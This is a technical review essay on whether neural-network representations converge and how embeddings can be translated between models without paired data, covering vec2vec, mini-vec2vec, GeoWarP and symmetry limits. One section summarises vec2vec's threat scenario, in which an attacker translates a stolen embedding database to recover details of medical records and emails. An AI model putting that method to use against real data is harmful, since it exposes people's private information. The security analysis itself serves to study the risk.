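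One test of this prediction trained text encoders on the same Flickr captions with different objectives and compared each with a separately trained image model. The encoder trained on pairs of different captions of the same image shared 6.2% of its ten nearest neighbours with the image model. The overlap was 4.7% for an encoder trained on two altered copies of each caption and 4.2% for one trained on next-token prediction, where chance is 1%. The order is as predicted, but all three are far below the match that a rotation would give.

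Grouping captions by image also gives the encoder information about which sentences describe the same scene. This information alone doesn't explain the gain, since next-token prediction on pairs of captions reached only 4.3%. A larger text encoder of this kind agreed with DINOv2 more than a 72-billion-parameter language model did, but an image-captioning model generated much of the encoder's training text and may have passed on some visual structure.

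### Shared attributes and scarce data

Bangachev and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't depend on one training objective. They propose that representations encode which attributes an object has, and that this list is the same for every model. In their formula,

f(X) = A (Z ⊙ M) + η

Z, the only term common to all models, is a list of ones and zeros showing which attributes object X has. M gives each attribute's strength, and ⊙ multiplies Z and M entry by entry. A contains the direction that the model uses for each attribute, and η is noise.

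For example, suppose a cat and a dog have four attributes each and share three: animal, furry and pet. If the attribute directions are at right angles and every strength is ½, each vector has length 1 and the cosine similarity is 3 × ¼ = 0.75, whatever directions the model uses. Two such models differ only by a rotation. If one of them encodes fur twice as strongly for every animal, its space is stretched along the fur direction, and the map between the models is linear but no longer a rotation. If it encodes fur more strongly for cats than for dogs, there may be no linear map.

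This account could explain Gröger and colleagues' finding that models agree on neighbours but not on distances. Objects that share many attributes will be neighbours in any sufficiently good model, but the exact distance between them depends on strengths that vary between models.

Bangachev and colleagues compared models using sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a vector as a combination of a few directions from a large set. After this step, the ten nearest neighbours usually agreed more between models, especially between modalities. Centring and rescaling the vectors also raised agreement for every pair of models, which suggests that part of the usual disagreement is a simple offset.

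The evidence about noise comes from common English words in language models and text-embedding models. Agreement was lower for rarer words, falling roughly in proportion to 1/√frequency, the usual rate at which statistical estimates lose accuracy as data become scarcer. The trend remained when Bangachev and colleagues compared only words of the same part of speech, or only words that are a single token in every model. Rare words may still differ from common ones in other ways, and the study tested no model larger than 4 billion parameters. If the explanation is right, a translation between models will be least reliable for things that seldom appear in the training data, and a goal may well depend on some of them.

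### When one modality lacks information

All these arguments depend on both models having access to the same facts. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) argues that images and text differ too much in what they contain for any linear map to match them, and that larger models will not change this.

They give an example in which two models share an analogy but no linear map takes the first model's space to the second's.

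| Concept | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | (1, 1) |
| B | 2 | (2, 1) |
| C | 3 | (3, 2) |
| D | 4 | (4, 2) |

Suppose one model places A, B, C and D at 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a second places them at (1, 1), (2, 1), (3, 2) and (4, 2). In both models, A is to B as C is to D, with a difference of 1 in the first and (1, 0) in the second. But no linear map takes the first model to the second. D is four times A in the first model, so a linear map that sends A to (1, 1) would send D to (4, 4) instead of (4, 2). Allowing a shift doesn't help, because the steps from A to B and from B to C are equal in the first model and unequal in the second. The second coordinate holds information that the first model lacks, such as the lighting in an image. A linear map can take the second model to the first by dropping that coordinate.

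Gideoni and colleagues show that a linear map from one space to another exists exactly when every weighted sum of concepts that equals zero in the first space also equals zero in the second. For the map to preserve distances, the two similarity structures must be equal.

To test the stricter condition, they compared models' cosine similarities on captioned photographs from the COCO collection. For two photographs of small birds, the cosine similarity was 0.97 between the captions but −0.06 between the images. The table gives the root-mean-square difference between two models' cosine similarities, relative to the 0.05 found for two sizes of one text encoder.

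| Models compared | Relative difference |
|---|---|
| Two sizes of one text encoder (MiniLM) | 1.0 |
| Two sizes of one vision model (DINOv3) | 1.3 |
| DINOv3 and MiniLM | 3.3 |
| CLIP's image and text encoders | 2.9 |
| DINOv3 and CLIP's image encoder | 10.9 |
| MiniLM and CLIP's text encoder | 11.2 |

Gideoni and colleagues emphasise that the difference is 3.3 between vision and language but 1.0 and 1.3 within one modality. These figures are weak evidence that modality is what separates the models. The two lower figures compare models from the same family, and models of the same modality from different families differ by about 11, much more than DINOv3 and MiniLM do. The measure also counts a constant offset as disagreement. If all of one model's similarities were 0.5 higher than another's, the difference would be 0.5 even if both models ranked every pair identically.

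The analogy test is more informative. Gideoni and colleagues took 15,455 word analogies of the form "A is to B as C is to D", such as "king is to queen as man is to woman", and collected about five to ten images for each of the 746 concepts. For each analogy they computed B − A + C and checked whether D was among the ten nearest concepts. Every text model succeeded more than 75% of the time, and every vision model less than 45%. However, the analogies come from a collection made for text, and many concern countries and capitals, which are hard to represent with a handful of photographs. The result shows that vision models lack much of the structure of language, but it is weaker evidence about whether they share the structure of things that are easy to see.

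A strict reading of the theorem also rules out too much, because no two real models satisfy exact equations, even within one modality. The practical question is whether an approximate map extends to concepts it was not fitted on. Gideoni and colleagues tested this by joining a vision model to a language model with a trained adapter and removing a few concepts, such as pizza, from the paired training data. Both models had already learned these concepts. A small system for matching images to text recognised them 3.8% of the time, compared with 81% when the paired data included them. A system with 7 billion parameters recognised them 21.5% of the time, compared with 87.3%. The adapters evidently learned some concepts one by one instead of learning a single map that covers them all.

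This is consistent with Balestriero and LeCun's theorem because the theorem assumes that each image and each caption determines the whole state of the world. Training on separate observations of one scene can also improve agreement by making models discard information that only one modality records. A goal that depends on that information could not then be translated.

### What the conditions imply

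| Condition | Map between the two spaces |
|---|---|
| Equal similarity structures, as in the idealised co-occurrence argument | Rotation or reflection, after centring |
| Whitened JEPAs with the same positive pairs and a gap | Rotation or reflection |
| Identical predictions and sufficiently varied outputs | Invertible linear map, at the last layer |
| Small KL divergence between predictions | Possibly no linear map, even approximately |
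| Information present in only one space | No exact map from the poorer space to the richer, though one may exist in reverse |

Existing language models come closest to the third row, but their predictions are not identical, so the theorem guarantees nothing about them. Maiorca and colleagues found empirically that orthogonal maps work between different image encoders, and these theorems do not fully explain why.

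If the map is linear, whitening both spaces turns it into a rotation. If x′ = Ax and both sets of vectors have identity covariance I, then I = A I Aᵀ, so A must be orthogonal. Whitening needs no pairs, only a sample of vectors from each model for the same range of inputs, but it also magnifies directions that are mostly noise. It can't determine which rotation is correct because, as Balestriero and LeCun point out, every rotation of a whitened set of vectors has the same averages and covariances. A method without pairs therefore has to use finer details of how the points are arranged.

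## Can embeddings be translated without any paired examples?

Researchers first found a map from the arrangement of points alone while working on word translation. In *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2018) learned a linear map between word vectors trained separately on two languages, without a dictionary. They trained the map against a discriminator, a network that learns to distinguish mapped vectors from real vectors of the target language. Once the discriminator does no better than guessing, the two sets of vectors overlap. Words that land next to each other then form a rough dictionary, and fitting a rotation to this dictionary improves the map. Balestriero and LeCun note that this line of work made it possible to translate words, and then sentences, without any parallel text.

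Søgaard and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, found that the approach fails on distant languages. Perhaps their spaces are too different for a good map to exist. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) gives this some support. It fits rotations to parallel sentences and finds that models trained on different languages match better when the languages are closely related. But the search may also fail to find a good map that does exist. Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Pairwise to Collective*, cite earlier work on word vectors in which this happened.

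Whole texts are harder to match than words. *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) points out that methods for matching words often exploit word frequencies or the fact that two languages have limited vocabularies in which most words have a counterpart. Two collections of sentences, however, may have no sentence in common.

### How vec2vec works

Jha and colleagues present vec2vec, their method for translating embeddings of whole texts, as a security threat. In their scenario, an attacker has stolen a database of text embeddings but can't run the model that produced them, and knows only something general about the texts, such as that they are in English. The attacker can run a different embedding model on other English texts. If the attacker can translate the stolen vectors into that model's space, existing tools can extract information about the original texts.

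The translator has three kinds of component, all of them small neural networks. An input adapter for each embedding model, A₁ or A₂, converts that model's vectors to a common format. A shared network T turns the result into a latent vector, which should be the same for a given text whichever model embedded it. An output adapter, B₁ or B₂, converts the latent vector into a vector for one of the two models. The translation from model 1 to model 2 and the translation back are

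F₁ = B₂ ∘ T ∘ A₁ and F₂ = B₁ ∘ T ∘ A₂

Training minimises a weighted sum of four losses, none of which refers to a matched pair:

- The adversarial loss is high when discriminators can distinguish translated vectors from real vectors of the target model, or latent vectors that came from model 1 from those that came from model 2.
- The reconstruction loss is the squared error after a vector passes through its own model's adapters, B₁ ∘ T ∘ A₁, and should come out unchanged.
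- The cycle-consistency loss is the squared error after a vector is translated to the other space and back.
- The similarity-preservation loss is high when translation changes the dot products between vectors. (The printed formula compares dot products from two batches of different texts, which is probably a slip.)

A small example shows why the adversarial loss is not enough. Suppose both models place four texts on a line, with "cat" at −3, "kitten" at −2, "truck" at 2 and "bus" at 3. The table shows where four possible translators map each text and which losses are zero for each translator.

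| Translator | Cat | Kitten | Truck | Bus | Adversarial | Cycle | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | −3 | −2 | 2 | 3 | zero | zero | zero |
| Swaps cat and truck, but not on the way back | 2 | −2 | −3 | 3 | zero | above zero | above zero |
| Swaps cat and truck both ways | 2 | −2 | −3 | 3 | zero | zero | above zero |
| Mirrors the line both ways | 3 | 2 | −2 | −3 | zero | zero | zero |

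All four translators produce vectors at −3, −2, 2 and 3, so no discriminator can distinguish them from real ones. Swapping both ways also satisfies cycle consistency, because the second swap undoes the first. But the swap changes the dot product of cat and kitten from 6 to −4, which the similarity loss penalises. The mirror image has zero loss, even though it puts every text in the wrong place. The method therefore works only if real embeddings have no such symmetry.

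In practice, vec2vec needs every part. Jha and colleagues trained a translator from the model GTE to the model GTR that reached a top-1 accuracy of 0.91. Accuracy fell to 0.00 without the similarity loss, the cycle loss or the discriminators on the latent vectors, and also without tuning of the hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training.

### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar texts

Jha and colleagues trained each translator on two sets of a million short passages, one for each model. The sets had no passages in common, but both came from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries and answers from Wikipedia. They tested the translators on other passages from the collection, in batches of 8,192. Picking at random would find the right passage about once in 8,000 attempts.

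The five main text models were GTR, GTE, E5, Stella and Granite. Top-1 accuracy for the 20 possible translations between them ranged from 0.82 to 1.00. The six translations among GTE, E5 and Stella are weak evidence, because all three models build on BERT and their vectors matched with an accuracy of 0.99 or 1.00 without any translation. For the other 14, untranslated vectors scored 0.00, so the translator produced the matches.

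The table gives a selection, including tests on 800 tweets and 8,192 medical records. The translators had trained only on Natural Questions.

| Translation | Same base model | Untranslated, Natural Questions | Translated, Natural Questions | Translated, tweets | Translated, medical records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stella to GTE | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GTE to E5 | yes | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.54 |
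| Granite to GTR | no | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Granite to GTE | no | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| GTR to E5 | no | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| E5 to GTR | no | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.01 |

Jha and colleagues describe the translators as robust to unfamiliar texts. This seems fair for tweets, although that test is easier because it has only 800 candidates. It seems too generous for medical records, where 11 of the 14 translations between different base models scored below 0.3. Translation could even make matching worse, as when GTE's vectors for the medical records matched E5's with an accuracy of 0.98 before translation and 0.54 after it.

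A translated vector can be useful even when it doesn't identify the exact record. Jha and colleagues compared translated vectors of patient records with the target model's embeddings of disease names, and counted a success if any of the ten nearest names applied to the patient. The success rate was 36% for records translated from Granite to GTE, compared with 13% without translation and 100% for GTE's own vectors. They also reconstructed text from the translated vectors of 50 corporate emails. For some pairs of models, a language model classified 80% of the reconstructions as revealing some information about the original, however little.

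Translation to and from CLIP, which learned from images as well as text, was much less reliable, although Jha and colleagues used only its text vectors here. Accuracy between CLIP and either GTE or E5 was 0.00 or 0.01 in both directions. The best result was 0.72, from CLIP to Granite.

The amount of data also matters. Jha and colleagues kept a million GTR vectors and reduced the number of GTE vectors. With 50,000 GTE vectors, the translator still scored 0.81, but with 10,000 it scored 0.01. An attacker with a small stolen database would get very little from this method.

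From these results, Jha and colleagues argue for a Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, networks with the same objective and modality, but different data and architectures, converge so closely that a translation between them can be learned without pairs. This is stronger than Huh and colleagues' hypothesis because it requires a procedure for learning the translation, but narrower because it covers only one modality at a time. The results on Natural Questions are good evidence for it among text-embedding models of similar size. There is less evidence for larger models. The only one tested was a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen. Jha and colleagues translated between it and GTE with an accuracy of about 0.9, but among only 1,024 candidates.

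### High cosine similarity without the right text

Jha and colleagues also report the average cosine similarity between each translated vector and the correct one. They compare vec2vec with optimal transport methods, which match two sets of points by minimizing the total mismatch between them. The optimal transport methods had an advantage because both sets contained vectors of the same texts.

| Translation | Method | Mean cosine similarity | Top-1 accuracy |
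|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTE | vec2vec | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Granite to GTE | optimal transport | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| GTE to Qwen | vec2vec | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Qwen to GTE | optimal transport | 0.85 | 0.00 |

The two methods score almost equally well on cosine similarity when translating from Granite to GTE, but optimal transport almost never finds the right text. Cosine similarity can be high even for the wrong text because a model's text vectors often share a large common component. Dar estimates that the average vector accounts for 30% to 70% of a typical vector's length.

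Suppose that every vector vᵢ in the target space has length 1 and that their average, m, has length 0.8. A useless translator that maps every text to m would still have a mean cosine similarity of 0.8 with the correct vectors, because the average of vᵢ·m/|m| is m·m/|m| = |m|.

Subtracting the average first would remove the effect. Otherwise, a high cosine similarity, such as 0.85, is very weak evidence that a translation preserves the differences between texts, which a goal depends on.

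### Choosing the run that worked

Adversarial training is unstable, so Jha and colleagues trained from several random starts and reported the best run. In an appendix, they measured the instability by training translators from 15 different starts. When the two models had the same base, 14 of the 15 runs reached a top-1 accuracy of at least 0.8, compared with only 3 when the bases differed.

The paper doesn't explain how the best run was chosen for the main results. The appendix uses top-1 accuracy, which requires known pairs. If that was also used to choose the run for the main results, the published result depended on known pairs even though the training didn't. The training losses, which need no pairs, might have been used instead, but the paper doesn't report whether low losses identify the successful runs. It is also unclear whether the hyperparameters were chosen using known pairs.

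If one run in five works, five runs have a 67% chance of producing at least one good translator. But someone who has no pairs and can't tell which runs worked has only a 20% chance of picking a good translator at random. Even one known pair would help a lot, because a translator that fails completely will almost never rank the right text first among 8,192. A proposal to use such a translator for a goal should therefore explain how to recognise a failed run.

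### Matching clusters

Dar's method, mini-vec2vec, avoids adversarial training and looks for a map that is nearly a rotation. It first subtracts each model's average vector from that model's embeddings and rescales the results to length 1.

1. Group each model's vectors into 20 clusters, separately for the two models. The texts differ, but the same broad topics should appear in both sets.
2. Work out which clusters correspond, using only the similarities between cluster centres.
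3. Treat the matched centres as anchors and describe every text by its similarity to them, as in relative representations. Repeat the clustering and matching 30 times and join the descriptions, so that a few bad matchings do little harm.
4. Pair each vector from the first model with the average of the 50 vectors from the second model whose descriptions are most similar.
5. Fit an orthogonal map to these approximate pairs.
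6. Apply the map, find new nearest neighbours in the target space, and fit it again, up to about 100 times. A final adjustment uses 500 clusters.

The second step is a quadratic assignment problem. If S and S′ are the two tables of similarities between cluster centres, the task is to find the matching π that maximises

Σᵢⱼ S(i, j) S′(π(i), π(j))

For example, suppose the first model has clusters for sport, politics and cooking, with similarities of 0.5 for sport and politics, 0.1 for sport and cooking, and −0.2 for politics and cooking. The second model has unlabelled clusters 1, 2 and 3, with similarities of 0.5 for 2 and 3, 0.1 for 1 and 3, and −0.2 for 1 and 2. If sport is cluster 3, politics is cluster 2 and cooking is cluster 1, all the similarities match, and the score (counting each pair once) is 0.25 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.30. If sport is cluster 1, politics is cluster 2 and cooking is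 cluster 3, the score is −0.19.

Twenty clusters can be matched in about 2.4 billion billion ways, too many to check. Dar's program starts from a random matching and swaps clusters as long as the score improves. It does this 30 times and keeps the best result.

Dar tested the method on the same five text models, using 60,000 sentences from Natural Questions. About 26,000 of these went to each model for fitting. Top-1 accuracy was between 0.96 and 1.00 for all 20 translations. The two translations between E5 and GTR scored 0.96 and 0.98, compared with 0.82 and 0.84 for vec2vec. A run took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, whereas vec2vec needs one to seven days on a graphics processor.

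This is stronger evidence of shared geometry than the vec2vec results. A flexible network might learn a complicated translation between two spaces with different shapes, but a near-rotation can succeed only if the shapes are already similar. The results also show that vec2vec needs large amounts of data because of its method, not because the problem requires them.

The main failures occurred between GTR and GTE. With 20 clusters the method often settled on a worse map, so Dar used 30 for this pair, which made failures rarer but did not eliminate them. The failures were mild, with top-1 accuracy still about 0.9. But Dar identified them by measuring accuracy on known pairs, and someone without pairs might not have noticed that the setting needed to change.

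### Independent tests on text and brain recordings

In *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) reran both methods on Natural Questions with ten pairs of text models. They measured error with FOSCTTM, the share of candidates that rank above the true match, which is 0 for a perfect map and 0.5 for random matching.

| Method | Average error | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
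| vec2vec | 0.4094 | 0.1628 |
| mini-vec2vec | 0.0003 | 0.0015 |
| GeoWarP, their own method | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |

An average error of 0.41 implies that most of the vec2vec translations failed. In Jha and colleagues' results, the correct text ranked between first and about fifth out of 8,192 on average, an error of less than 0.001. The low success rate across random starts could explain much of this difference, if the new test did not select the best runs. The new test may also have used less suitable settings. Either way, vec2vec seems unreliable without careful selection and tuning, but the claim that these text spaces can be matched without pairs has held up well.

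*Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) applies mini-vec2vec to brain recordings of people looking at images, mapping one person's recordings to another's without using the fact that both saw the same image. Schnaus and colleagues tested a method of this kind on 56 pairs of people and found an average error of 0.035, about the same as with GeoWarP. The result shows that the approach isn't limited to text embeddings, although brains are not separately trained neural networks.

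### Matching classes of images to words

Images and text are harder to match, because the representations of vision and language models are much less similar than those of two text models. In *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) began with a small version of the problem. They represented each class of image, such as "cat" or "airplane", by the average of its image vectors in a vision model and by the average of the vectors of several text descriptions in a language model. They then looked for the matching that made the distances between classes most similar across the two models, which is again a quadratic assignment problem.

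With only ten classes, a computer can check every matching. Most combinations of models did better than the 10% expected by chance. The best vision model, DINOv2, reached 80% on CIFAR-10 with one language model and 100% on a similar set of images with another. Because the search was exhaustive, the errors in the 80% result must come from wrong matchings that fit the distances better than the correct one. Roads and Love had found such matchings with other concepts.

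The quality of the search also mattered. In a comparison on ten classes where the best-fitting matching was also the correct one, two common approximate methods found matchings that fit fairly well but were only 34% and 38% correct on average.

For larger problems, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers selected subsets of classes that DINOv2 or another vision model arranged in much the same way as the language model. Their program could accurately match subsets of up to about 40 classes. But they used the correct pairing to choose the subsets, so the results don't show that someone without pairs could find such subsets or match an arbitrary set of 40 classes. The computation also grows with the fifth power of the number of classes, and even with 100 classes they could not confirm that they had found the best matching.

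They also built an image classifier without labelled images. It grouped CIFAR-10 images into ten clusters and matched the clusters to the ten class names using geometry alone. Its best average accuracy was 51%, compared with 10% for guessing. This is a small example of attaching words to a vision model's categories without paired data, though the classifier was given the correct list of names.

### Matching individual images to captions

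Schnaus and colleagues' later method, GeoWarP, matches individual images and captions. It finds a starting map by matching 30 clusters several times, much as mini-vec2vec does. It then takes random batches of 10,000 images and 10,000 captions, finds the best one-to-one matching between them under the current map, and fits a new orthogonal map to that matching. It repeats this 100 times.

The experiments covered seven vision models and three language models, using photographs from COCO and their captions. No image used for fitting had its own caption in the text set. The method's average error was 0.154, compared with 0.223 for mini-vec2vec and close to 0.5 for vec2vec. CLIP, which was trained on 400 million matched images and captions, had an error of 0.0006.

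An error of 0.154 means that, among 10,000 captions, about 1,500 would rank above the correct one. The map finds the right kind of scene but not the right caption. It still chose the correct class name out of ten for 47% of CIFAR-10 images on average. The method also did fairly well, with an average error of 0.236, when the images and captions came from different collections, so it does not depend on hidden pairs in a single dataset.

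Success depended heavily on how similar the two spaces were. Across pairs of models from fields including medicine, chemistry and astronomy, CKA accounted for 69% of the variation in error. But CKA requires matched inputs, so researchers can use it to explain a failure afterwards but not to predict one when they have no pairs. Schnaus and colleagues acknowledge that there is no reliable way to tell from unpaired data whether two spaces are similar enough.

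### Pooling several models

Yin and colleagues use paired embeddings within each modality, which are easy to obtain and which the other methods ignore. Running several vision models on the same images shows exactly which embeddings correspond, and the same is true of language models and texts. This doesn't require any image to be matched with a caption.

The method joins the vectors that all the vision models compute for an image and compresses the result to 768 numbers. It does the same for the text models, then runs the main GeoWarP procedure once to find a map between the two pooled spaces. Ordinary paired fits connect each model to its own pool, so this single map provides a translation for every combination of vision and language model.

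They compared the methods on 21 such combinations, with five random starts each, and counted an error above 0.05 as a failure.

| Method | Average error | Failures out of 105 |
|---|---|---|
| vec2vec | 0.478 | 105 |
| mini-vec2vec | 0.230 | 102 |
| GeoWarP | 0.146 | 68 |
| Pooled models | 0.010 | 0 |
| Orthogonal map fitted to about 41,000 true pairs | 0.004 | 0 |

*Unpaired Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2026) describes another method and claims that it clearly outperforms earlier ones, but the method failed all 105 times in Yin and colleagues' test.

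Pooling probably helps because the peculiarities of single models partly cancel out. The two pooled spaces had a CKA of 0.73, compared with 0.48 to 0.68 for single vision and language models. The pooled map was still less precise than one fitted to pairs. On a separate collection of photographs, it ranked a correct caption first for 22% of images, compared with 36% for the paired map. Pooled fitting also needed enough data, and new fits failed on two of three smaller collections of images with detailed captions.

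The method did very well on English and Chinese, two distant languages. Yin and colleagues fitted the map without translated pairs, using five sentence encoders for each language and 30,000 sentences from each half of a collection of TED talks. In the run they examined, the correct Chinese sentence ranked first for 89.5% of English sentences, compared with 92.9% for a map fitted to pairs. Matching single encoders gave an average error of 0.277, and pooling the encoders reduced it to 0.002. So distant languages may share structure even when a method fails to align them.

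This success does not carry over directly to a single inaccessible model, because pooling requires several models on each side that have processed the same inputs. An engineer who wants to match the learned concepts of one new AI system would first have to obtain several comparable systems.

### When the wrong map scores higher

Yin and colleagues also examined why GeoWarP failed on single pairs of models. For each failure, they compared the score of the map GeoWarP chose with that of the better map obtained by pooling. The score measures how close the mapped images lie to the captions matched with them, and it uses no true pairs.

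In 48 of the failures, GeoWarP's map was partly right. The better map scored higher in 44 of these, so the search had missed it and a more thorough one might have found it. In the other 17 failures, GeoWarP's map was little better than chance, yet the better map scored higher in only 2. More searching would not have helped in the remaining 15, because a nearly random map fitted the two clouds of points better than a mostly correct one did.

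They therefore propose a different check. To test a map between one vision model and one language model, they fit maps between other models and count how often these match the same images with the same captions, since independent errors should seldom agree. Across 161 maps, 124 of which had failed, this check ranked a successful map above a failed one 97% of the time, compared with 87% for the score itself. This partly addresses the problem of choosing a run without pairs, but it does not provide a threshold that works on every dataset. One chosen on COCO rejected 13 of 20 successful maps on another set of images and captions.

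No version of the method worked for X-rays and other medical scans with their captions, or for molecules with written descriptions, and both pooled and single-pair fits stayed near chance. For the medical scans, even an orthogonal map fitted to true pairs had an error of 0.15, so the two spaces may not have had enough in common. For molecules, the map fitted to true pairs had an error of only 0.056, so a fairly good rotation existed, but wrong maps had higher scores.

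## When does structure single out one correspondence?

Searching longer for a better fit can't help when a wrong map fits two clouds of points better than the right one, as happened in some of Yin and colleagues' tests. Even with perfect data and unlimited computing time, how much the shapes of the two clouds can determine about the map depends on their symmetries. Whether that is enough depends on the goal, since some goals can be met even when the map is uncertain.

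### The symmetry condition

Suppose models A and B process inputs from the same source, and the true map R takes A's vector for each input to B's vector for that input. Then R maps A's whole cloud of vectors onto B's.

A symmetry of A's distribution is a transformation S that moves the points but leaves the distribution unchanged, as a quarter-turn does to the corners of a square. If R maps A's cloud onto B's, then so does R∘S, which applies S first and then R. If S and R are both orthogonal, R∘S also preserves every distance. A procedure that uses only the two clouds therefore has no basis for choosing R over R∘S.

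If R is an orthogonal map that carries A's cloud exactly onto B's, then every other such map has the form R∘S, where S is a symmetry of A's cloud. If R′ is another such map, applying R′ and then R⁻¹ carries A's cloud onto itself. This composition is a symmetry S, so R′ = R∘S.

Now let r(x) be the score that a goal gives to an outcome at x in A's space. To score the same outcome in B, an engineer takes B's vector back to A's space and applies r. The true map leads back to x, and the rival leads back to S⁻¹x. Undoing a symmetry is also a symmetry, so all the maps give the same scores exactly when

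r(Sx) = r(x) for every allowed symmetry S

If the condition fails for even one S, structure alone does not determine the goal. Asking only for the right ranking of outcomes doesn't help, because r(x) and r(Sx) have the same distribution over the inputs, and two scores with the same distribution that rank the inputs in the same order must be equal.

The same problem arises when a program learns to translate one kind of image into another without paired examples. *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* (Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues, 2026) shows such methods turning a handwritten 7 into a rotated picture of some other digit. The output looks like a real rotated digit, and the outputs as a whole have the right distribution, but the digit has changed.

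### A Gaussian cloud

Suppose a cloud of outcomes has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred on zero, with variance 4 along the first coordinate, variance 1 along the second and no correlation between them. As in the earlier medical example, the first coordinate is the gain in health, the second is the cost, and the goal is (1, 0), so an outcome's score is its first coordinate. An orthogonal map that preserves this cloud must map the long axis to itself, so it can only reverse each axis or leave it unchanged.

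| Symmetry | (x, y) goes to | What the goal rewards |
|---|---|---|
| No change | (x, y) | better health |
| Reverse the second axis | (x, −y) | better health |
| Reverse the first axis | (−x, y) | worse health |
| Reverse both axes | (−x, −y) | worse health |

All four maps fit perfectly, but two of them reverse the goal. Only the first map preserves the goal (1, 1). All four preserve a goal that depends on x², such as avoiding extreme effects on health in either direction. The structure of this cloud determines how unusual an outcome is, but not whether it is unusually good or bad.

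In d dimensions with distinct variances, each axis can be flipped independently, so 2^d orthogonal maps fit perfectly, or about 10^231 for 768 dimensions. Salmona, Delon and Desolneux (2021), in *Gromov-Wasserstein Distances between Gaussian Distributions*, find the same freedom to flip axes when they look for the map between two Gaussians that changes distances least. If several axes have equal variance, any rotation among them is also a symmetry, so infinitely many maps fit perfectly.

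Allowing more kinds of map allows more symmetries. The representations of two language models that make identical predictions may differ by any invertible linear map, so a search that covers such models has to consider every invertible linear map. For example, the map from (x, y) to (2y, x/2) is linear but not orthogonal. It preserves the cloud, because 2y has variance 4, like x, and x/2 has variance 1, like y, but it turns the goal of better health into a goal of higher cost.

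Allowing curved maps makes it even harder to single out one correspondence. In one dimension, a map can send the value at the 10th percentile to the value at the 90th, the 20th to the 80th, and so on. This reverses the order of all values but preserves the distribution, even if it is lopsided. Shrestha and colleagues report that such transformations exist for every continuous distribution under mild conditions. Structure-only alignment therefore depends heavily on restricting the search to orthogonal maps, and this restriction is justified only to the extent that distances in the two models match.

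### Skewed and clustered data

Vec2vec and mini-vec2vec can work because real embeddings are not Gaussian. Suppose the health coordinate is 4 for one treatment in five and −1 for the rest. Its mean is still 0 and its variance is still 4, but the distribution is skewed, with a few large successes and many mild disappointments. Reversing the axis would give a few large failures and many mild successes, changing the average of x³ from 12 to −12, so the sign can be determined from the data.

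If only the health coordinate is skewed, two of the four maps fit perfectly, because reversing the cost axis doesn't affect the fit. Both maps preserve the goal (1, 0), but one reverses the goal (0, 1). So structure can determine one goal and leave another undetermined in the same pair of spaces.

Clusters have a similar effect. Three equal clusters at the corners of an equilateral triangle have six symmetries. If the triangle's sides have lengths 3, 4 and 5, the only symmetry is the identity, which moves nothing. Text embeddings have many clusters with different sizes and uneven spacing, because people write more about some topics than others. For mini-vec2vec, Dar conjectured that the similarities between cluster centres contain enough information to identify the matching uniquely. He acknowledged that this is not a trivial assumption, but the method's success on text embeddings supports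 the conjecture for those models.

Clouds that contain the same items also share the irregularities of that finite sample, which can identify the matching even when the underlying distribution is symmetric. In *Aligning Embeddings and Geometric Random Graphs*, Even, Ganassali and colleagues (2024) study a Gaussian cloud with the same variance in every direction, so every rotation is a symmetry of the distribution. They rotate the points, shuffle them and add noise of standard deviation σ to each coordinate. In high dimensions, the best-fitting map still recovers nearly the whole matching when σ is small. Their theorem requires at least 2 log n dimensions for n points, or about 18 for 10,000 points. It limits the share of mismatched points to 60σ², apart from terms that become small in large problems. When σ is 0.05, that limit is 15%.

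This advantage disappears when the two clouds come from different texts, as in the vec2vec experiments. Two separate samples from a symmetrical distribution have different accidental irregularities, so all the information has to come from the shape of the distribution.

### What one known pair adds

One known pair can remove a lot of ambiguity. In the Gaussian example, an engineer can find each model's long and short axes without any pairs. Suppose a known outcome lies at (3, 1) along A's axes and at (−3, 1) along B's. Then only the first axis must be reversed. With exact data, a single pair determines all d signs unless one of its coordinates is zero.

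Shrestha and colleagues prove a similar result for nonlinear maps. One random matched pair is enough to identify the map if each coordinate of the first space influences only some coordinates of the second, in a pattern unique to it. In practice, they used up to ten pairs for 128 × 128 pixel images. The assumption is reasonable for images, where a change to one region often affects only a small part of the result. It is doubtful for two language models, because a typical rotation mixes every coordinate with every other. If all the axes have equal variance, a single pair also leaves every rotation around that point possible.

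### Near-symmetries

An exact symmetry is rare in real data. A more common difficulty is a near-symmetry, a wrong matching that fits almost as well as the right one. In this example, a model represents four treatments by health gain and cost:

- surgery, which helps and is expensive, at (2, 1)
- exercise, which helps and is cheap, at (2, −1)
- no treatment, at (−2, −1)
- a useless operation, at (−2, 1)

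The four points form a rectangle. Of the 24 ways to match them to another copy of the rectangle, four preserve all the distances, and two of those four swap the helpful treatments with the unhelpful ones.

Moving one corner of the rectangle removes its exact symmetries. The table gives the distances for the rectangle, for an irregular quadrilateral with surgery at (3, 1), and for two models in which one corner moves much less. Model A has surgery at (2.2, 1), and model B has the useless operation at (−2.2, 1).

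| Pair | Rectangle | Surgery at (3, 1) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery and exercise | 2 | 2.24 | 2.01 | 2 |
| No treatment and useless operation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.01 |
| Exercise and no treatment | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Surgery and useless operation | 4 | 5 | 4.20 | 4.20 |
| Surgery and no treatment | 4.47 | 5.39 | 4.65 | 4.47 |
| Exercise and useless operation | 4.47 | 4.47 | 4.47 | 4.65 |

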